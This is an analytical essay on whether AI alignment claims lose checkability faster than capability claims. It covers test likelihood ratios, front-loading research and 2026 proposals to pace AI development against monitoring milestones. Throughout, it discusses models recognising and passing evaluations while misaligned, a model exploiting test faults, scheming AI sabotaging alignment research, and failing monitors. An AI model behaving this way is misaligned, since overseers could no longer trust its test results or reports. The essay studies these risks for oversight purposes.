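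A test can be highly informative even if nobody would survive being wrong about its result. Second chances still help people check claims indirectly, because those who survive their mistakes learn which tests to trust. A capability team that has scaled up many ideas has some record of which small experiments predicted large gains. An alignment team can build such a record for minor misbehaviour but not for catastrophes.

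Griffin adds that it is hard to compare the speed of the two fields because there is no common unit for their progress. Researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of ability before systems reach that level. If they don't, it won't help much that capability claims became harder to check at the same rate.

### How much judgment has left to lose

The evidence that human judgment declines is suggestive but incomplete, since nobody seems to have tested the same evaluators on increasingly capable models. AI assistance might slow the decline. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such assistance can go, and finds it hard to see how it would let average crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

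One commenter worries that training could hide the problem even if the AI isn't scheming. Researchers might train an AI to judge alignment methods and find that it does well on easy and moderately hard problems. But the AI may have learned to recognise either good methods or methods that merely look good to people. Both would lead to the same answers on problems people can check, but to different answers on harder problems, where nobody could tell which of the two the AI had learned.

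For some questions about alignment, however, judgment is already so poor that it can't get much worse. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that he and Paul Christiano honestly disagreed about alignment for ten years while their audience couldn't work out who was right. Another reader argues that bad philosophical ideas can survive indefinitely, because the people who hold them can rise in their field and hire others who agree. In science, the reader says, opponents of a bad idea can keep gathering evidence until its defenders give in, as the proponents of plate tectonics did.

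These are good reasons to think that some alignment claims are hard to check, but they don't show that such claims are *becoming* harder to check. Checkability should fall most where human judgment works well today and nothing can replace it, such as when people read a transcript to see whether a model misbehaved.

### Capability research has the same weak points

Much of the daily work in capabilities and alignment research is the same. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* suggests that many alignment tasks are typical of software and machine learning engineering, such as debugging complicated code and finding high-quality training data. AI-written code that nobody has read is therefore a problem for both fields.

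Measurements need interpretation too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay looked up the reabsorption time of certain neurotransmitters (chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) and found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The commenter thinks one of the experiments measured something else, perhaps how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. Capability researchers can make the same mistake with a benchmark if scores rise for reasons other than the ability they meant to measure.

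Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests the right explanation, researchers can test it. The commenter objected that this only works if somebody suggests it. A person can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its report that the paper looks fine. Carlsmith doubts that this problem is unique to alignment, at least when the AI isn't scheming. He compares it to asking an AI for a new model architecture and then testing whether the architecture makes training more efficient. The developer can test any design the AI suggests, but won't find out whether the AI overlooked a better one.

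The comparison works for research ideas but not for safety claims. A developer who finds one good design loses little by missing another, but someone who claims a model has no dangerous flaw needs to know that testers haven't missed one. Claims that a model *can't* do something have the same weakness, because testers may have missed a method that works.

Capability claims also become harder to test as models improve. METR has already had to replace tasks that were too short for the best models, and a government may wait decades to learn whether superhuman advice about a treaty was good. Griffin thinks such scarce feedback affects capability and alignment research more equally than dangerous feedback does.

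Carlsmith takes some comfort because these problems also slow capability research, and companies that want to sell AI for hard-to-check work have a commercial reason to solve them. But he warns that AI might speed up AI research well before it can automate science in general, so better ways of checking scientific work could arrive when much of the time for alignment research has gone. He adds that a scheming AI could do honest capability research while sabotaging alignment research, so its good record on capabilities would be a poor reason to trust its work on alignment.

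### Flaws that a weaker evaluator can see

In some respects alignment claims may remain checkable for longer. A client who can't judge a superhuman lawyer's strategy can still discover that the lawyer invented a court case or read somebody's private email. Someone else can find the evidence as long as she can recognise it, just as Go players far weaker than KataGo could see that it had lost.

This helps researchers who want to show that a safety method fails, since one clear example is enough. A participant in a related forum discussion pointed out that alignment researchers, unlike capability researchers, have to think about how future systems might scheme. The participant didn't expect this to make much difference, and usually found the worst case substantially easier to think about than the average one.

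If Hubinger is right, people might also still be able to read a model's internals after its work becomes too advanced for them to follow. Yudkowsky is generally pessimistic about people's ability to evaluate alignment research, but he makes an exception for interpretability because researchers can see the results and verify that they are good.

Both advantages help more with catching a misaligned model than with confirming that a model is aligned, because a client who has found no invented cases doesn't know whether she missed any.

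### Measuring what a test is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a passed test should change an evaluator's mind:

L = (chance that a true claim passes) / (chance that a false claim passes)

When a claim passes the test, the evaluator multiplies her previous odds that it is true by L. If L is 1, true and false claims pass equally often, so passing is not evidence that a claim is true. The higher L is, the stronger the evidence.

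Suppose an aligned model passes a behavioural test 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. Then L is 99/10 = 9.9. If a more capable misaligned model recognises the test and passes 60% of the time, L falls to 99/60 = 1.65, even though the aligned model's pass rate has not changed.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. A pass on the original test lowers her estimate to about 2.5%, while a pass on the weakened test lowers it only to about 13%. She would need passes on five independent tests of the weaker kind to lower it further than one pass on the original test does. The tests may not be independent, because a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise others.

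A *failed* test remains strong evidence of misalignment. At first, a misaligned model is 90 times as likely to fail as an aligned one (90% against 1%). Later it is still 40 times as likely (40% against 1%), so one failure would raise the evaluator's suspicion from 20% to about 91%. But a misaligned model now fails much less often.

The next table compares this test with three others, again using invented numbers.

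| Claim and test | Chance that a true claim passes | Chance that a false claim passes, before and after models improve | L, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is aligned: it behaves well in staged scenarios | 99% | 10%, 60% | 9.9, 1.65 |
| The model can do a task honestly: an automatic scorer accepts its work | 95% | 5%, 50% | 19, 1.9 |
| The model can't do a dangerous task: it fails when testers ask it to | 99% | 5%, 50% | 19.8, 1.98 |
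| A formal proof is valid: a proof checker accepts it | 99% | 0.0001%, 0.0001% | 990,000 for both |

A proof checker stays useful as AI systems become more capable because an invalid proof is no more likely to pass when a more capable system writes it, unless that system finds a bug in the checker. A valid proof might still occasionally fail, for example because the computer runs out of memory.

However, the ratio L depends on exactly what the claim is. If the claim is that a famous conjecture is true, someone also has to write the conjecture correctly in the checker's language. If mistakes in this step let 2% of false claims through, L is only about 50. That is still good evidence, but most of the remaining doubt is about whether someone translated a short statement correctly, not about the proof.

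The automatic scorer loses more of its value than the alignment test. In this example, a model that can't do the task has learned to fool the scorer half the time, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's tests. So a capability claim can become harder to check just as quickly as an alignment claim if its verifier is easy to fool.

A capability test is easier to repair than an alignment test. A tester who suspects the scorer can give the model's program to someone who needs it and see whether it works. If it doesn't, she can fix the scorer and perhaps bring the false pass rate back down to 5%. She also has plenty of weak models on which to measure that rate. To measure it for the alignment test, she needs models she knows are misaligned, and most of the available ones have planted flaws or flaws that were easy to notice. Her estimate of the rate could stay at 10% while the true rate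 rose to 60%. After a pass, she would then put the chance that the model is misaligned at 2.5%, when it should be 13%.

This seems to me the best argument that alignment claims will lose checkability faster, because evaluators may not notice that their tests have stopped working. Revenue, the final check on capability, provides almost no evidence of alignment. An aligned model would try to earn the billion dollars from the earlier example, but so would a model that cared only about the reward button and would steal it once it could. Both would be about equally likely to succeed, so L is close to 1 for the claim that the model is aligned.

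Evidence from a model's internals could offset some of the loss. Suppose a monitor of the model's activations passes 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones, so its L is 3. If its errors are independent of the behavioural test's, an evaluator can multiply the two ratios. Even with the weakened test, the combined L would be 4.95, and a model that passed both would reduce her suspicion from 20% to about 5%. This works only if the monitor stays accurate on stronger models, which nobody has established.

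### Expected changes by type of claim

Nobody has measured these pass rates across several generations of models, so the last column of the table gives expectations based on how each verifier works.

| Claim | Kind | Main verifier | Expected change as models pass their evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proved this formal statement | Capability | Proof checker | Very little, as long as people can tell what the statement means |
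| The model can do tasks that a program scores | Capability | Automatic scorer | Falls when models fool the scorer or outgrow the tasks, but testers can often repair or replace the test |
| AI can run a profitable business or raise chip output | Capability | Accounts and physical output | Little, though results stay slow and their causes unclear |
| The model gives better advice than any expert | Capability | Expert opinion | Large fall, because few results arrive in time to correct the experts |
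| The model can't do a dangerous task | Capability | Failed attempts to make it do the task | Large fall, because it may hide the ability or need a method nobody has tried |
| The model broke a clear rule on this occasion | Alignment | Transcripts and other records | Slow fall while the records are reliable and people understand the rule and the action |
| The model misbehaves less often than its predecessor | Alignment | Behavioural tests and audits | Large fall if models recognise the tests, possibly without anyone noticing |
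| The model has no hidden aim | Alignment | Audits and readings of internals | Large fall for audits of behaviour, uncertain for internals |
| The model would stay safe if it could take control | Alignment | No safe direct test | Already very hard to check, and indirect evidence probably weakens further |

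## Should alignment research be done early, while AI can still be checked?

If alignment claims about later models will be harder to check, one response is *front-loading*, which means doing alignment research early, while people can still check the results. A researcher with a new test for dishonesty can run it on a current model, read the transcripts and count the lies that the test missed. If she ran it on a model whose work she couldn't follow, she couldn't count the lies that the test missed.

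A researcher's count of the lies a test misses applies only to the models she studied. A test that misses 5% of a current model's lies might miss half of a later model's. But if she repeats the count on each new generation, she will learn how quickly the test is getting worse and can extrapolate from that trend once she can no longer count. The earlier she starts, the more data she will have for that extrapolation.

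### Hubinger's reasons not to wait

The usual alternative is to make as much progress as possible before the hard problems appear, and then have the best available model work on them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", but he gives four reasons for people to start on the hard problems themselves:

1. AI will take over research gradually, so people will probably still be doing much of it when the hard problems appear.
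2. Developers have to align the AI researcher too, which may already require solving some of the hard problems.
3. People who haven't worked on these problems won't know what they need the AI researcher to do, and can't tell it how well it is doing.
4. Companies in a race may not have time to wait for the AI to find the answers.

The point about feedback fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose reviewers already knew the questions well. A company that put off the hard problems until AI could work on them would have few reviewers who knew those problems as well.

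The point about aligning the AI researcher depends on whether models become good at research before they become hard to align. If they do, developers could have a trustworthy AI researcher in time. Hubinger doesn't claim to know which will happen first.

He adds that early work with model organisms can be worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing about solutions from it, because it can show that the hard problems are real. He thinks the rest of the world will need such evidence before it invests much in solving them.

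### Carlsmith's sequence

Carlsmith also wants AI to do most of the research, but he cares about the order in which people automate it. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP and let it help with the rest.

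His route to automating the whole field has three stages:

1. People automate empirical alignment research, which they can check with experiments and formal methods.
2. They use these AI researchers to improve the ways of evaluating research. The AI could test methods of assisted oversight, look for better ways to detect scheming, and study how models' behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
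3. They use the improved methods to evaluate AI's conceptual research, which people would otherwise have to judge just by thinking about it.

This approach front-loads the research that makes later research easier to check. It leaves a gap between the second and third stages, because a method that works well on experiments may not work on philosophy. A scheming AI could widen that gap by sabotaging the research on evaluation.

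Carlsmith also worries about more ordinary failures. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts to give feedback. Even a developer with a working MVP might not give it enough time or computing power. He has no "fancy responses" to these problems and says people simply have to do the work and make the time.

### Leike's smaller target

Leike's plan in *Alignment is not solved* requires less early work, because developers would need only a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, an equally capable AI could too.

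He thinks such a researcher is within reach, and has some evidence from his own company. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models have passed the brainstorming interview that its alignment team gives to job candidates. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The managers clearly valued these tools, but their answers also suggest that people were still doing most of the valuable work.

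If Leike is right, researchers can leave the hardest problems for later, but they still have a deadline. People can follow an AI's work only while the AI is near their level, and an AI that speeds up research may not stay there long. Leike warns that there might not be much time to work out how to align superintelligence once AI research is automated. So he and Hubinger agree that the period when people can follow the work is valuable, and disagree mainly about how much people have to solve themselves before it ends.

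### The case for waiting

Early researchers may also work on the wrong thing. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem *nearsightedness* in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years making AI safer might find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that waiting for better tools would have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

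He made exceptions for four kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, which saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement** creates lasting skills or capacities, so an early start gives people longer to use them.
- **Growth** brings in more people or money. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred extra hours of work later.
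- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Hiring more people for the last year doesn't help much if each stage depends on the one before.

When Ord wrote, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away, which made nearsightedness a severe problem. The problem is much less severe in 2026 because researchers can study models that already deceive people and break into other companies' computers.

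Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models weren't yet capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now considers models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This is a good argument against certain experiments in 2023, but a weaker one against conceptual work. Researchers learned from early arguments about deceptive AI what to look for once models could deceive.

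Even findings from 2026 may not carry over to later AI systems. An interpretability tool could stop working when developers change how models are built, and a fix for today's cruder misbehaviour may not work on a model that hides its aims well. Later researchers will also have far more help. If AI can run a thousand experiments in the time a person needs for one, a year of human effort today may save them only a few days.

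Serial depth limits that advantage, because a thousand copies of an AI can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each has to wait for the one before it. Ord was least sure about this effect and noted that business examples suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. That was no reason to hurry with 25 years to go, but it matters more now that some developers expect AI to speed up AI research within a year or two.

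Ord assumed that people would understand the problem better as it got closer, and did not consider that they might get worse at checking solutions, which would be another reason to start early. Methods for evaluating research also fit his description of self-improvement, since people can keep using them. His argument therefore supports Carlsmith's choice of what to do first, even though it counts against doing most other research early.

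### A hundred findings now or a thousand later

Whether to do the research early depends on how many findings researchers can produce and what share of them they can check. In an invented example, researchers can produce 100 findings now and check 80% of them. If they wait, AI will help them produce 1,000, but they will be able to check only 20%.

| | Checked findings | Unchecked findings |
|---|---|---|
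| Research now | 80 | 20 |
| Research later | 200 | 800 |

Waiting gives them more than twice as many checked findings. If they use only those, waiting is clearly better. If they also rely on unchecked findings, whether waiting is better depends on how many of those are false and how much harm the false ones do.

Suppose for simplicity that every checked finding is true and worth 1 point. An unchecked finding is also worth 1 if it is true, but costs h points if it is false. If a share q of the unchecked findings is false, their average value is

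u = (1 − q) − qh

The early research is then worth 80 + 20u and the later research 200 + 800u. The early research is worth more only if u is below about −0.15. If 10% of the unchecked findings are false, u is that low only when a false finding does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a true one does good.

| Share of unchecked findings that are false | Early research is better if one false finding cancels out more than |
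|---|---|
| 5% | 22 true ones |
| 10% | 10.5 true ones |
| 20% | 4.8 true ones |
| 40% | 1.9 true ones |

For an ordinary finding, such as a slightly better way to train a model to be polite, a false result might waste a few weeks, so waiting to do the research would be the better choice. But if a false finding leads a company to deploy a scheming model, the harm could outweigh the benefit of thousands of true findings.

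A careful developer who knew u was negative would ignore the unchecked findings and keep the 200 good ones. So in this example, early research is better only if people would rely on findings they should ignore. They might rely on them because a competitor does, or because they haven't noticed that their checks no longer work.

The example also assumes that the two options are exclusive and that every early finding stays useful. If only half of the checked early findings apply to later models, the early research yields 40 useful findings instead of 80. But early research could also make later research easier to check. Raising the share of later findings that are checked from 20% to 28% would add 80 checked findings, as many as the early research produced. This is the strongest case for doing alignment research early, and it applies mainly to research on evaluation.

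### Slowing AI down to gain time

Developers could delay the models that people won't be able to check, instead of rushing alignment research. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if necessary. They warned that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

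The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are unsure how close companies are to fully automating AI research or how risky it would be, so they recommend preparations that would have little downside if the fears prove exaggerated.

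In September, Amodei argued that companies should slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to work on alignment.

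The heads of several rival companies supported him, but governments did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Government opposition matters because a company that slows down alone gives its own researchers more time but can't stop a less careful competitor from building the model it was worried about.

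### Safety cases for training

A slowdown helps evaluators only if they can still trust the evidence afterwards. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for gathering such evidence during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures that would help keep models checkable. Developers would store transcripts where agents can't alter them, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress if that rate crosses a threshold. They would also hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to write reasoning just because it scores well.

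OpenAI wants developers to work towards full safety cases for training, but calls these an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

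### Limits tied to monitoring

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. He also thinks AI will help with alignment research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the gains it could bring to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If he is right, the prospect of plentiful AI labour is a weaker reason to delay alignment research.

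In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to above 45%.

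Perplexity has a serious weakness as a measure because it doesn't capture progress from training after the pretraining stage. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from this later training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Pachocki proposes using other measurements too, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures that OpenAI published.

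On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

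### A head start for safety research

The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Alignment researchers would therefore have two or three months to study the model, and use it in their own research, before it helped build a successor.

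Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports. That is very little time to study a new model, about an eighth of the time AI's time horizon takes to double at the pace Faisal reported. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work.

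Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but doesn't explain how he would know whether it can.

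Limits tied to monitoring raise the same difficulty, because it is hard to check that a monitor works on a more capable model. Pachocki has suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as a possible milestone, but he hasn't specified what it would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. Developers could at least choose the milestone now and test candidate monitors on models whose misbehaviour people can still recognise. If they wait until they need the monitor, they may have to rely on the new model's own behaviour to decide whether the monitor works.
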